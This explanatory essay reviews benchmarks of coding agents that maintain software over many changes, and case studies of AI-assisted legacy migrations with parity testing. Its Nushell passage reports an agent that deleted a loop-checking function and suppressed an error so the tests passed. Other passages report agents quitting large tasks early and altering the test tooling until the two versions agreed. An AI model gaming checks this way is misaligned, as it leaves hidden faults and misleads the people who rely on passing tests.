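*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 100 tasks from 68 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an early version of a project with a later one, separated on average by 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes) of human work. The agents have to develop the early version until it passes the later version's tests. "CI" stands for continuous integration, the practice of merging small changes often and running the tests after each one.

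Two agents, normally running on the same model, share the work. The "architect" reads the failing tests, looks for the causes in the code, and writes up to five urgent requirements in ordinary language. The "programmer" edits the code to meet them. An outside program then runs the tests, and the architect gets the new list of failures. This repeats for at most 20 rounds, so the agents make fewer and larger changes than the people who wrote the 71 commits.

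If the programmer breaks a test, the test appears on the architect's next list, so the agents can repair the regression. But neither agent may run the tests itself, whereas an ordinary coding agent would run them and catch many of its regressions before handing the work over.

### How SWE-CI scores a run

After each round, Chen and colleagues calculate the normalized change, which measures how far the project has moved from the early version towards the later one. If the project passes at least as many tests as it did at the start, the formula is:

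normalized change = (tests passed now − tests passed at the start) ÷ (tests the later version passes − tests passed at the start)

If it passes fewer than at the start, the formula is:

normalized change = (tests passed now − tests passed at the start) ÷ tests passed at the start

A value of 1 means that the agents have caught up with the later version, and −1 means that they have broken every test that passed at the start. EvoScore is a weighted average of these values over all N rounds, where a₁ is the normalized change after the first round:

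EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺaᴺ) ÷ (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

(In the last term, aᴺ means the value after round N, not a power.) With γ = 1, every round counts equally. A larger γ gives later rounds more weight, which favours agents whose early work makes later work easier. The zero-regression rate is the share of tasks in which no round broke a previously passing test.

For example, an early version passes 100 tests and the later version passes 120:

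| Round | What the agents did | Tests passed | Normalized change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed 10 tests | 110 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Fixed 5 tests, broke 10 | 105 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Fixed the remaining 15 | 120 | 1.00 |

With γ = 1, the EvoScore is 1.75 ÷ 3, or 0.58. With γ = 1.5, it is 0.66, because the good last round counts for more. The task still lowers the zero-regression rate, even though the agents later repaired everything they broke. If they broke something in three out of four tasks, the rate would be 25%.

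EvoScore penalizes regressions lightly. It uses net totals, so fixing 15 tests and breaking 5 scores the same as fixing 10 and breaking none. Falling below the starting point also lowers the score only slightly. In the example, passing 95 tests would give a normalized change of −0.05, while passing 105 gives +0.25. The zero-regression rate is more useful for a company that depends on what its software already does.

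### Which models avoided regressions

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models. Only the two Claude Opus models, probably Opus 4.5 and 4.6 given the date, had a zero-regression rate above 50%, and most models were below 25%. The Opus models also led on EvoScore, where GLM-5 did well too and newer models always beat older ones from the same company. Most models finished fewer than half of the tasks.

The comparison somewhat favours strong models because they often finished early, while weaker models tended to use all 20 rounds and so had more chances to break something. Agents progressed fastest in the first four rounds, then worked mostly on whatever had proved difficult.

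Regressions became more frequent as the work went on for 12 of the 20 models, which is only weak evidence of a trend because chance alone would give about 10. For 11 of the 20, each regression affected fewer tests in later rounds.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the human code on tasks the agents solved. Most models followed formatting conventions better than the humans, but all 20 did worse on an index that penalises complicated code. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents' code is harder to maintain. They may be right, but *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* found that no such property of the code predicted when an agent would struggle with the next task. Most of the extra difficulty came from tests that the agent's earlier work had broken.

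### How SWE-Milestone builds a sequence

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, a benchmark first called EvoClaw, rebuilt the history of seven open-source projects as a series of tasks. Single commits are a poor unit for this, since many only correct a typo. A whole release is too coarse, because it merges hundreds of commits into a single update and hides how they depend on one another. A milestone is a group of commits that together deliver one piece of functionality. An agent-driven process, with some human guidance, constructs the milestones in five steps:

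1. It collects the commits between two releases and drops those that touch only documentation or other files outside the program itself.
2. It picks out "seed" commits that later work built on, and groups the other commits around them by shared files, dates and discussions.
3. It works out which milestones depend on which, mainly from the project's record of who last changed each line.
4. It splits milestones that are too large and merges those that are too small.
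5. It rebuilds the project one milestone at a time and checks that each version compiles and that its tests run.

This produced 98 milestones in five programming languages, with 109 dependencies between them. The average milestone changes 570 lines in 27 files. One milestone moves go-zero, a framework for web services, to a new version of the library it uses to access a database. The new version has a different way of attaching extra code to each database command, so the agent has to rewrite that part of go-zero and make sure it still logs slow commands.

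The agent takes tasks from a queue, and a new task appears once the agent has submitted everything it depends on. The agent works in the same copy of the project throughout, keeps its memory of earlier tasks, and can't revise a submission. Hidden tests score a snapshot of the code while the agent continues working. The agent is instructed to check that existing functions still work and may run the project's own tests, but unlike the architect in SWE-CI, it doesn't get a list of failures.

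Three formulas give the score for a milestone:

recall = required tests fixed ÷ required tests

precision = (tests fixed + 1) ÷ (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The average milestone has about 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for behaviour that must not change. An agent that fixes 15 of the 17 and breaks 30 of the 6,218 has a recall of 88%, a precision of 35% and a score of 50%, even though 99.5% of the old tests still pass. A score of 38% therefore doesn't mean most of the software has stopped working.

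### From 80% to 38%

These are results for seven of the 15 combinations of scaffold and model. (OpenHands is an open-source scaffold that works with models from different companies.)

| Agent and model | Score | Recall | Precision | Milestones passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.0% | 55.2% | 37.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.3% | 56.3% | 37.8% | 11.6% |
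| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.6% | 47.6% | 29.6% | 5.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3 Codex | 28.9% | 49.7% | 27.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Pro | 24.3% | 32.7% | 25.5% | 13.4% |
| OpenHands, Kimi K2.5 | 20.2% | 31.4% | 26.3% | 8.5% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.2 Codex | 13.5% | 26.7% | 12.7% | 4.8% |

Deng and colleagues also gave agents the same milestones separately, starting each time from the original project's correct code. Frontier models then scored above 80%. The gap between the two setups was largest on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% starting from correct code and 21.1% building on its own. On another project, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash starting from correct code beat every model building on its own code, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

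The agents scored within 20 points of full marks when they did the tasks separately, and at least 40 points lower when they did them in sequence. Task difficulty can't explain this gap, because the tasks were the same in both settings. The later milestones also didn't seem to be much harder in themselves, since agents that started from correct code kept gaining at a fairly steady rate to the end.

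The 80% partly reflects how the researchers prepared the tasks. Agents wrote a specification for each milestone from the original change, and people revised it until strong models typically scored 80–90% on separate runs. That ruled out unfair tasks, but it means the 80% doesn't predict how an agent would do on a request that hadn't been revised this way. The gap is still informative, because the agents had the same specifications in both settings.

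Part of the gap may also come from how broken tests are counted. The tests that must keep passing at each milestone are the ones that passed in the original project at that stage. If an agent breaks one in its second milestone and never repairs it, the test seems to count as broken in later milestones too. This is reasonable, since the software is still broken, but it means one early mistake can lower many scores.

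### How errors carry over

Agents kept adding features at a nearly constant rate, but their precision levelled off. They could still program, but the code they were building on contained more and more old faults. Most of the milestones they passed in full came early and depended on little else.

Deng and colleagues tracked every test that broke during Claude Opus 4.6's runs in Claude Code until it passed again or the run ended. Late in the sequence, failures increasingly came from earlier milestones or from tests that could no longer run. Logic errors, where the agent changed the right thing incorrectly, accounted for about 57% of the events tracked. The rest came from leaving out a required part or making unnecessary changes. A language model classified the events, so the shares are approximate.

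Agents also did damage that the tests missed. Nushell, a command-line program with its own programming language, was supposed to report an error when a user wrote `break` or `continue` outside a loop. The original programmers added a check and exempted one known false alarm. An agent instead deleted the function that recognised loops and suppressed the error in every block of code. The tests passed only because another routine happened to catch the user's mistake. If a later task needed the deleted function, somebody would have to write it again.

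The agents' effort also changed over the course of a sequence. In the first half, they often needed fewer steps than for the same milestone alone, because they had already worked with the code. Towards the end, some made frantic edits and others gave up early. The worst results came from agents that kept rewriting the same files without running tests. Agents that read and searched the code more tended to do better, though this may only be because stronger models read and search more.

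### Harder tasks and fresh sessions

Agents can fail at large changes even without inherited errors. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 48 tasks, each requiring them to update a Python project from one release to the next, starting from correct code. A task counted as solved only if every relevant test passed. GPT-5.2 solved at most 22.9% of these tasks, compared with 72.8% of the single-issue tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The tasks that no agent solved combined about 15 pull requests (proposed changes) on average, while the easiest had fewer than two.

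SWE-EVO's abstract gives GPT-5.4's 25% as the best result, but its results table has two higher ones. With a scaffold called SWE-agent, GLM-4.7 solved 39.6% of the tasks and GLM-5 solved 37.5%. With another scaffold, OpenHands, the same models solved only 4.2% and 8.3%. Each of the 48 tasks is worth about two percentage points, so chance can't account for differences this large, and something about the scaffold must have mattered a great deal.

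The average change in SWE-EVO is about 610 lines, close to the average in SWE-Milestone. So the high scores on separate milestones are probably due in large part to clear specifications and partial credit. If a company asks an agent for a release-sized change from rough notes, the change may well fail by itself, and whatever it breaks will still be there for the next change.

SWE-Milestone's two settings differ in session length as well as in inherited errors. Agents working in sequence do so in one very long session, and the scaffold repeatedly summarises their earlier work to make room. *SWE-Chain* (2026) avoids this by starting each upgrade in a new session, while the agent still keeps its own code from one release to the next. It covers 155 upgrades across 12 chains of releases from nine Python packages.

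Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but passed only 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour, with a precision of 80.6%. GPT-5.5 was close behind, at 57.5% and 80.1%. The averages for all nine combinations were 44.8% and 65.4%. These precision figures are much higher than SWE-Milestone's, partly because the models are newer and partly because SWE-Chain counts a broken test only once, when it stops passing. The agents also had one chance to fix errors that prevented the tests from running, such as a missing file. Without that chance, average precision was 54.0%, so the agents could fix some of the apparent regressions once they saw an error message.

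With both leading models, about 92% of the tests passed at the end of a chain, but around 40% of the tests for newly requested behaviour failed. A company that looked only at the overall pass rate would probably miss those failures.

SWE-Chain's most worrying result for legacy systems comes from a small side experiment on one chain, for the testing tool pytest. When the specification listed only the problems to solve, Claude Opus 4.7 had a precision of 7.8%, meaning it broke about 12 tests for every one it fixed. Adding the expected behaviour and the constraints raised its precision to 88.1%, and raised GPT-5.5's from 9.5% to 92.1%. The share of new behaviour that worked rose much less, by 3.5 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.9 points for GPT-5.5.

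One fault in a testing tool can break hundreds of tests at once, so the size of the effect may be specific to pytest. But the direction makes sense, because the constraints specify what the agent must not change. In legacy systems, these constraints are typically undocumented.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Even a small risk per change adds up. If each change avoids a regression with probability p, and the changes are independent, the chance that n changes all avoid one is:

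chance of no regression = pⁿ

An agent that avoids regressions in 99% of its changes has about a 49% chance (0.99⁷¹) of causing none over 71 changes, the average number of commits between the two versions in SWE-CI. To raise that chance to 90%, it would have to avoid regressions in about 99.85% of its changes (0.9^(1/71)). That allows one regression in roughly 670 changes.

| Chance that one change breaks nothing | 20 changes | 71 changes | 500 changes |
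|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 15% | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 95% | 36% | 2.6% | practically zero |
| 99% | 82% | 49% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 93% | 61% |

The first row is close to what *EvoArena* (2026) measured. Agents broke something that should have kept working in 7.1% to 11.1% of steps, depending on the model. Giving them a memory of earlier changes lowered the average from 9.1% to 6.3%, but over 71 steps that would raise the chance of no regression only from 0.1% to about 1%. Some of the failures may have carried over from earlier steps, and the steps were probably larger than a typical commit, so a year of small changes should go better than this.

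Estimating p from SWE-CI is harder. A zero-regression rate of 50% over 20 rounds would imply that each round was safe 96.6% of the time. But the best models often needed fewer rounds, and the same rate over fewer rounds would mean that each round was riskier.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the changes are independent, but a regression makes later ones more likely. For example, once an agent has broken the way a billing program stores due dates, it may build payment plans and reminders on the broken dates. The formula gives only the chance that nothing ever breaks, so it doesn't measure how far the damage spreads once something does.

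Later changes can also repair a regression, so the formula underestimates the chance that the system ends up with nothing broken. If agents repaired regressions at the 14–33% rate in the BOBA study, an agent with p = 0.99 would have a 54–62% chance of finishing 71 changes with nothing broken, instead of 49%. The repairs in that study came within a request or two, so a fault that survives the first few changes will probably remain until a person finds it.

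Some changes are much riskier than others. Changing the layout of a file that 14 programs read is riskier than correcting the wording of a letter, which is nearly harmless. Unless it is extreme, uneven risk has little effect on the overall chance of avoiding a regression. For example, if ten of the 71 changes each had a 5% chance of breaking something and the other 61 had about 0.34%, the average would still be 1%, and the chance of no regression would be 48.5%. But a company could then have its best people check those ten, and if they caught every regression in them, the chance would rise to 81%.

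Projects differ as well, so an average can mislead. If an agent never broke anything in half of its projects and had p = 0.98 in the others, its average p would be 0.99. About 62% of the projects would get through 71 changes without a regression, compared with 49% if p were 0.99 in every project. A project in the difficult half would have a 24% chance.

### Newer models

The newest models in these four studies are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, from spring 2026. Current models would probably do better, but Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a similar benchmark, suggests that progress on this kind of work has been slow. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. The agent writes a program from scratch and then extends its own code as new requirements arrive. The agent sees a few examples but no tests.

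| Model | Passed the stage's own tests | Passed this stage and all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.1% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29.6% | 14.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.1% | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 8.2% |

Each row shows the model's best-ranked run. GPT-6 Astra got 32 of the 196 stages right with everything before them also right, up from 29 for GPT-5.5. Claude models improved more. On single issues, agents have almost no room left to improve. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

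GPT-6 Astra passed the tests for 62 stages, but it had already failed an earlier stage before 30 of those passes. Judging the agent only by its latest task would have made it look about twice as reliable as it was.

The low scores exaggerate the problem in one respect, because a single missed special case fails a stage and, in the stricter column, every stage after it. Most models in the table passed the core tests, which cover the main behaviour, in around 70% of stages. A small program built from scratch is also quite unlike an old payroll system.

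### Would a legacy system be better or worse?

All of these benchmarks use modern code, and the four main ones use open-source projects with good tests. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a project without a reliable test suite can't enter SWE-Milestone. Chen and colleagues considered only Python projects that had a test suite, more than 500 stars on GitHub and at least three years of active maintenance. A fair objection is that results from such projects are weak evidence of how well agents would maintain a bank's COBOL code.

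Some features of the benchmarks make agents look worse than they would in a company. No person reviews the work between changes. The projects also change quickly, while a year's work on an old payroll program may be mostly new tax rates and small corrections. And open-source tests often check internal details, so some of the tests that agents break would never matter to a user.

But most of the differences probably make the benchmarks easier for agents than legacy work. In a well-tested project, an agent can find and undo much of its own damage by running the tests, although SWE-CI doesn't allow this. The agent also gets clear specifications, many of them checked by people, and it may have seen the project's later versions in training. On a legacy system it would have none of this help, and SWE-Chain's experiment with vaguer specifications gives some idea of the result. For changes of the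 same size, agents would very likely cause more regressions in a legacy system than in these benchmarks.

The company would also see fewer regressions. A regression is counted only if a test fails, so a poorly tested system can have a better record than a well-tested one. If an agent breaks something in 10% of its changes to an insurer's old program, and the program's few tests catch one regression in ten, the insurer records a regression after 1% of changes. It then concludes that it has about an even chance of getting through 71 changes without a regression, when the real chance is about one in 1,800.

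## Company migrations and how they were checked

If an old program has almost no tests, a company can still check its migration by writing tests that record what the program does, as Feathers recommended. *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) calls these characterization tests and requires every later change to pass them. The company can also use a parity harness, which runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares the outputs. It can keep trying new inputs as long as the old program still works.

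Three projects published between July and September 2026 checked their migrations in different ways. At a Brazilian software company, an engineer compared the old and new code by hand. Mistral, a French AI company, built a parity harness for an energy operator. American Express used an agent to help generate tests for programs it had moved from COBOL to Java. Of the three, only Mistral sells the agents it writes about.

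### Twelve features in an hour

Alves and colleagues used Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to move 12 features of the Visual Basic shopping-mall system to C#. The features come from two add-on modules, one that charges shops for water and energy and one that handles purchasing. For each feature, the agent got read-only access to the original source code, a template for the new project, and written conventions. It then had one session to do the whole job. It could revise its work any number of times, but nobody corrected the work or returned it for changes.

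The 12 sessions averaged 4 minutes 54 seconds each, and in total they took 59 minutes and cost $50.29. These figures cover only the agent's work. Alves's inventory of the old code and comparison of the two versions presumably took much longer than an hour, and a company that wanted to rely on the result would have to do something similar.

The agent reproduced 231 of the 331 business rules and database operations, or 70%. The average per feature is higher, at 80%, because the agent did well on the simple features, which contain few rules and operations. It completely reproduced only one feature, which manages the amount of energy contracted for each meter, so its success rate would be one in 12 under OpenAI's all-or-nothing rule for COBOL migrations.

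The study excluded human corrections by design, so it doesn't show how much a round of review would have improved the results. Alves and colleagues expect it would help, and cite earlier work in which human feedback made translated code considerably more faithful.

Deciding whether a rewritten rule was equivalent took some interpretation. A second engineer reviewed the same 160 business rules and, like Alves, counted 110 as equivalent, but the two disagreed on 11 rules. In one case, the agent correctly rewrote a check that no two mobile devices share an identification number, but the new program never ran it when a user added or changed a device. The second engineer accepted this, but Alves did not. Alves's reading is safer because the new program would have let duplicates through.

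### Missing code

Of the 100 items that the agent got wrong, it left out 94 and wrote code that did the wrong thing for the other six. Of the omissions, 42 were functions alongside the main feature, such as data imports, reports and email notifications. Another 22 were single database operations, 20 were single rules, and ten were connections to other modules.

Users would easily notice some omissions, such as a missing report, but others would take longer to spot. When somebody enters a purchase request in the old system, the program saves it and emails the people who have to approve it. The agent's version saved the request and its items but never sent the email, so the request could go unapproved because no approver knew about it. One of the few outright mistakes was also hard to notice. The new program created a new record each time a mobile device synchronised, while the old one first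 checked whether a record existed.

The agent did much better when rules were where a programmer would expect them. Three of the four medium-sized features kept most of their rules in well-organised class files, and the agent reproduced 92–95% of those rules. It often missed rules scattered through the code for the screens, even in tiny features. The brand-management feature has only 926 lines, yet the agent lost a filter that hides invalid records from the list. This weakness matters for legacy systems, where scattered rules are normal.

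The agent also seems to have stopped too soon on the hardest work. The purchase-request feature was the largest, at almost 12,000 lines, but the agent spent 5 minutes 15 seconds on it, barely more than the average, and reproduced 44% of its items. Agents in RepoMod-Bench also gave up early on large programs. The study tested only one agent and two complex features, though, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

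Group Software supplied its own system and supported the study, and Alves, the main judge, works there. But the company had no agent to sell, and the paper reports many failures.

### A simulator with no tests

Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, published on September 9, describes moving 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator. This migration had a harder starting point because the program, which simulates underground reservoirs, had no test suite and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and comments.

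Fortran 77 makes such code hard to follow. Routines share data through COMMON blocks, areas of memory that any part of the program can change. Variable names have at most six characters, and a misspelled name silently creates a new variable. Mistral also wanted the C++ to have a modern structure, so the new code would not match the old line by line and nobody could check it by reading the two side by side.

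So before any migration, Mistral built a parity harness. It works like this:

1. The operator's reservoir engineers flag critical points in the middle of the calculation, in addition to the final results.
2. An agent adds lines to the Fortran program that write out its state at those points.
3. A C++ test loads the saved state, runs the new module and compares its numbers with the Fortran ones.

Checking values at intermediate points makes faults much easier to locate. If the final reservoir pressure is the only value checked and it is wrong, the mistake could be anywhere in thousands of lines. Loading the Fortran program's values into each test also gives each new module a correct starting point, so an error in one module can't affect the next module's test. Agents in SWE-Milestone had no such starting points, and their mistakes accumulated.

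### How equal the numbers have to be

Mistral defined agreement as numerical equality. This is a strict standard because computers store most fractions only approximately, and the order of operations can change the last digit. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Restructured code often adds numbers in a different order, so a correct translation can fail a test for exact equality.

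The usual remedy is a tolerance. The test accepts the new number if

|new − old| ≤ a + r × |old|

where r is the allowed relative difference and a is a small fixed allowance for values near zero. With r at one millionth and a at zero, a gas density of 42.71834 could be off by about 0.00004. That density is Mistral's own example of a saved value. Because the figure has seven digits, it fixes the reference only to within about one part in eight million, and a test against it needs at least that much slack. The new program also had to work with PETSc, a library for solving large systems of equations, and two solvers generally agree only to the accuracy at which they stop.

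A single error tolerance for the whole program may not be enough to check a migration. Hanawa (2026) describes how an agent adapted a Fortran weather program of more than 250,000 lines to run on graphics processors. The workflow compared 162 pieces of the program, number by number, with values saved from a real typhoon simulation. Five pieces showed discrepancies. One cause was a tiny difference that pushed a value across a threshold, so the program took a different branch. Another was subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which magnifies any error in them.

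Suppose a weather program produces snow below 0 °C and rain otherwise. If the old code computes −0.000001 °C and the new code computes 0.000001 °C, the temperatures agree within any sensible tolerance, but the old code produces snow and the new code produces rain. Loosening the tolerance could hide real mistakes elsewhere, and tightening it would reject good code. Someone who knows the physics has to review such cases, and in Hanawa's project these cases went back to the program's developers.

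### What Mistral's agents did, and where people came in

The agents documented the Fortran before they translated it. Mistral wrote a parser that built a tree of which routines call which, then started more than a hundred agents on it. They began with routines that call no others and worked upward, so an agent describing a large routine could build on descriptions of the smaller ones. Each agent could consult the relevant PDFs. A reviewing agent checked the proposed text at regular intervals and ordered corrections. The documentation was placed next to the code, where it would have been useful even if the operator had abandoned the migration.

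Mistral needed three attempts to translate the Fortran code into C++. In the first, a single agent worked alone on each routine, and the job ran for a week. The resulting C++ worked but kept the Fortran's structure, with the COMMON blocks copied as global data and the jumps left in place. In the second, each module had separate agents for planning, coding, testing and quality review. The code was much better, but agents would stall on a bug after trying a few fixes, and nobody was there to help.

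In the third, a person ran a workflow of coding, testing and reviewing agents on one module at a time, and stepped in when the agents got stuck. Mistral lists the balance between agent autonomy and human review as one of its main lessons.

The first attempt shows a weakness of parity as a standard. The customer paid for a program that people can maintain, and code can produce the right numbers without being maintainable. The first attempt might have passed under an acceptance rule based only on matching outputs.

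Sfiligoi (2026), of the San Diego Supercomputer Center, describes a project that moved a physics program of roughly 60,000 lines from Fortran to C++ within a few months. Tools based on language models "on their own proved inadequate".

Mistral's account is also an advertisement, since the tools used were the company's own coding agent and document-reading service. It doesn't name the customer, so outsiders can't examine the code or question the engineers. It is still more credible than most such accounts because it reports two unsatisfactory attempts.

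### A parity test on a small program

A parity harness that takes its inputs from saved production data can miss a rule entirely. Suppose an insurer's old program calculates refunds for customers who cancel a yearly policy. It multiplies the premium by the days left, divides by the number of days in the policy year, and drops any fraction of a cent. If the result is under $5, it pays nothing.

An agent rewrites the program, but the new version rounds to the nearest cent and always divides by 365. The insurer then runs every cancellation from March 2025 to November 2026 through both versions. The first three rows below are typical of these cancellations.

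| Premium | Days left | Days in policy year | Old program | New program, first version | New program, rounding corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $730.00 | 100 | 365 | $200.00 | $200.00 | $200.00 |
| $500.00 | 100 | 365 | $136.98 | $136.99 | $136.98 |
| $365.00 | 4 | 365 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| $732.00 | 100 | 366 | $200.00 | $200.55 | $200.54 |

The harness catches the rounding error on the $500 policy, and the agent corrects it. All the recorded cases now match, but they don't include the last row's 366-day policy year. A policy year has 366 days only if it includes February 29, and every policy year that included February 29, 2024, had ended before the recording began. The next 366-day policy years start in March 2027, and the new program will overpay refunds on those policies by about 0.3%.

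Measuring the old program's branch coverage would have shown the insurer that its recorded cases were incomplete. The old program makes two decisions, whether the policy year has 366 days and whether the refund is under $5, and each has two outcomes. The recorded cases reach three of the four outcomes, so branch coverage is 75%, and the insurer can see from the missing outcome what to test next. Measuring the new program would not have revealed the gap, because the agent left out the 366-day decision and the recorded cases reach both outcomes of the $5 decision, which gives 100% branch coverage.

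### Searching for inputs

When a program has only two decisions, a person can work out the missing input in a minute. The largest program that Ferenczi and colleagues tested has 432 branches, and they used software to search for inputs. They measured coverage of the COBOL code, which avoids the problem in the insurer's case. The Java came from a rule-based translator built at American Express, so the study measures how well an agent helps check a migration, not how well an agent would write one.

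The search begins without a language model. Six algorithms choose the input values and the simulated replies in different ways:

- Two of them cover combinations, making sure that every pair, or every group of three, of the possible values occurs in some test. Ten fields with five values each have nearly 9.8 million full combinations, but a few dozen tests can include every pair.
- Two others spread the tests out, either by sampling each range evenly or by choosing inputs far from those already tried.
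- One keeps the best test for each general kind of run, such as a clean finish or an early exit after an error.
- The last one learns which values have tended to open new branches and tries those more often.

This approach is called search-based test generation. After each round, the software pools the branches that the six algorithms have reached and starts again from the best set of tests. It stops when two rounds in a row find nothing new.

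All six got stuck within two or three branches of one another. Ferenczi and colleagues conclude that the obstacle was the programs rather than the algorithms, which seems right given how different the algorithms are. Some code runs only after a long chain of earlier steps has set several internal switches and the simulated files and databases have returned exactly the right replies in the right order. Random variation will almost never produce such a sequence.

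### Forcing the door

The agent comes in only when the search has stalled and the analyser has found what blocks a paragraph, which is a named block of COBOL code. It proposes a small change to both the COBOL test version and the Java. The change may let the test supply a value that the program would normally get from outside, or it may call the blocked paragraph directly from some other point. Ferenczi and colleagues call these changes mutations. (In ordinary mutation testing, by contrast, programmers plant faults to see whether the tests catch them.)

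The system keeps a mutation only if it reaches new branches and the two programs still behave alike. Each time the system keeps one, the six algorithms search again from the newly reached code.

On the 4,114-line program, which resembles the company's production code, search alone ran 110 of the 142 paragraphs and 54 of the 146 links between them. Mutations raised this to 135 paragraphs and 101 links, and the run covered 397 of the 432 branches without human intervention. On a 924-line open-source program, the run reached 24 paragraphs, eight of them through mutations, but a person had to help when the agent failed to apply a lesson from one case to a similar one. The abstract's "nearly complete coverage" overstates the result for that program, where 38 of the 146 branches never ran, leaving branch coverage at 74%.

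Coverage from tests that call a COBOL paragraph directly is weaker evidence than ordinary coverage, because these tests check what the paragraph does but skip the condition that normally determines whether it runs. The Java version could have that condition wrong and still pass. Ferenczi and colleagues reduce this problem by preferring mutations that reach a paragraph through the program's normal flow.

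The perfect final score, with 166 of 166 tests matching on the largest program, doesn't show how the Java would do on new inputs, because the agent kept proposing repairs until the two versions agreed on these tests. Some repairs changed the tool that produces the runnable COBOL test version. If a repair made that version less like the real program, the two versions could agree and both be wrong.

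### Why the old bugs come along

Any method that uses the old program as the reference will preserve its bugs, including "broken-as-usual" behaviour that has become part of the product. In the insurer's case, the policy terms may promise refunds rounded to the nearest cent. If they do, the agent's first version was correct for the $500 policy, and changing it to pass the harness introduced an error.

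In the first stage, American Express plans to carry the COBOL program over to Java with its faults, because whoever maintains the Java would have to investigate every difference. It plans to improve the program in a second stage, once people trust it. This is sensible, because a company that moves and fixes a program at the same time can't tell an intended difference from a mistake. But the company still has to carry out the second stage, and someone has to remember which recorded results were suspect.

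*AgentModernize* (2026) takes expected results from a specification instead, to avoid what it calls the circularity of testing a translation against itself. But its agents work from the old code, settings, database layouts and any surviving documentation, so the new program and its tests may share a misreading, as they can when one agent writes both. Comparing the new program with the running one at least involves no interpretation.

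### What matching outputs can't show

Even a large random sample of real cases can miss rare errors. If the new program gives a wrong answer in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n random cases all match is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that chance is about 5%. So 3,000 matches are good evidence that fewer than one case in a thousand is wrong, but an insurer with a million transactions a month could still have almost 1,000 monthly errors. The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the sample, and the 366-day policies did not.

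Ferenczi and colleagues compare only which paragraphs ran, the order of calls to outside systems, and the final values. They acknowledge that their method would miss differences in intermediate values between checkpoints or in how COBOL and Java round floating-point numbers. Mechanical Orchard's *Mainframe modernization is a verification problem* adds that language models tend to miss details below the level of the business rules, such as how a file encodes its numbers. Mechanical Orchard sells a platform for this kind of checking, but failures on Legacy-Bench support its claim.

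Comparing the outputs of the old and new programs doesn't show whether the new one is fast enough or works correctly under load. A new payroll program can write the right file but take nine hours, missing the bank's 6 a.m. deadline. A new ordering program may match the old one when a test harness sends orders one at a time but, unlike the old one, sell the last item twice when two customers order it at once. For its tests, American Express replaced its old databases and message queues with PostgreSQL and RabbitMQ, which is fine for comparing results but can't show how the program will perform with the production systems.

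Checking for parity also doesn't help with changes that are meant to alter behaviour. If the insurer decides to start paying refunds under $5, a correct program will fail the third row of the table. The insurer has to write a new expected result for that rule and keep the old ones for everything else. Test Double, which sells consulting on such projects, warns in *The Dangers of Seeking Parity in Legacy Modernization* that aiming for complete parity often causes delays, wastes money and leaves improvements undone. It is reasonable to drop features nobody uses, but a company needs to know which ones those are first.

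### Anthropic's advice on acceptance

Anthropic (2026), which sells Claude Code, recommends in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* that a company build a "judge" before it starts a migration. The judge is a set of tests that can run against both the old program and the new one from outside. Tests that depend on the old program's internals have to be rewritten or dropped, and other agents should check that the rewriting hasn't weakened them. The company then runs the judge on the original program, which should pass, and on deliberately broken code, which should fail.

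The last step takes little effort and is easy to forget. The insurer could put the 365-day error into a copy of its old program and run its recorded cases on that copy. All of them would pass, so the insurer would know before the migration that its recorded cases can't catch this error.

In one of Anthropic's two examples, Jarred Sumner, who co-founded Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used Claude Code to move it from the language Zig to Rust. Bun already had a large, strong test suite to check the work against. The agents wrote a million lines in less than two weeks, for about $165,000 in model use, and the new code passed every test. Nineteen regressions turned up after the team merged it. The team has fixed them all, and 19 is not many for a million lines. But legacy systems usually lack the good tests and the founder's leadership that Bun had.

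In the other example, Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, had no suitable tests for an internal Python tool. Claude wrote a script that ran seven real-world scenarios through both the old version and the new TypeScript one and compared the results. After all seven passed, Claude designed a broader set of tests and ran it four nights in a row, fixing what broke. The broader tests revealed small faults that the seven scenarios had missed. Seven scenarios would clearly be too few for a payroll system.

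The guide's claim that the worst case is now "you delete the branch and try again" is true only if the company discovers the failure before it depends on the new program. Deleting the branch can't undo a wrong refund discovered six months after the switch.

Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* is more cautious. It tells companies to define the target, a certificate and a promotion policy. The certificate is presumably the evidence a company requires before accepting new code, and the promotion policy the rule for moving that code into production. Anthropic also warns that although agents can finish the code in months, the project's pace still depends on change management, the work of getting an organisation ready for the new system.

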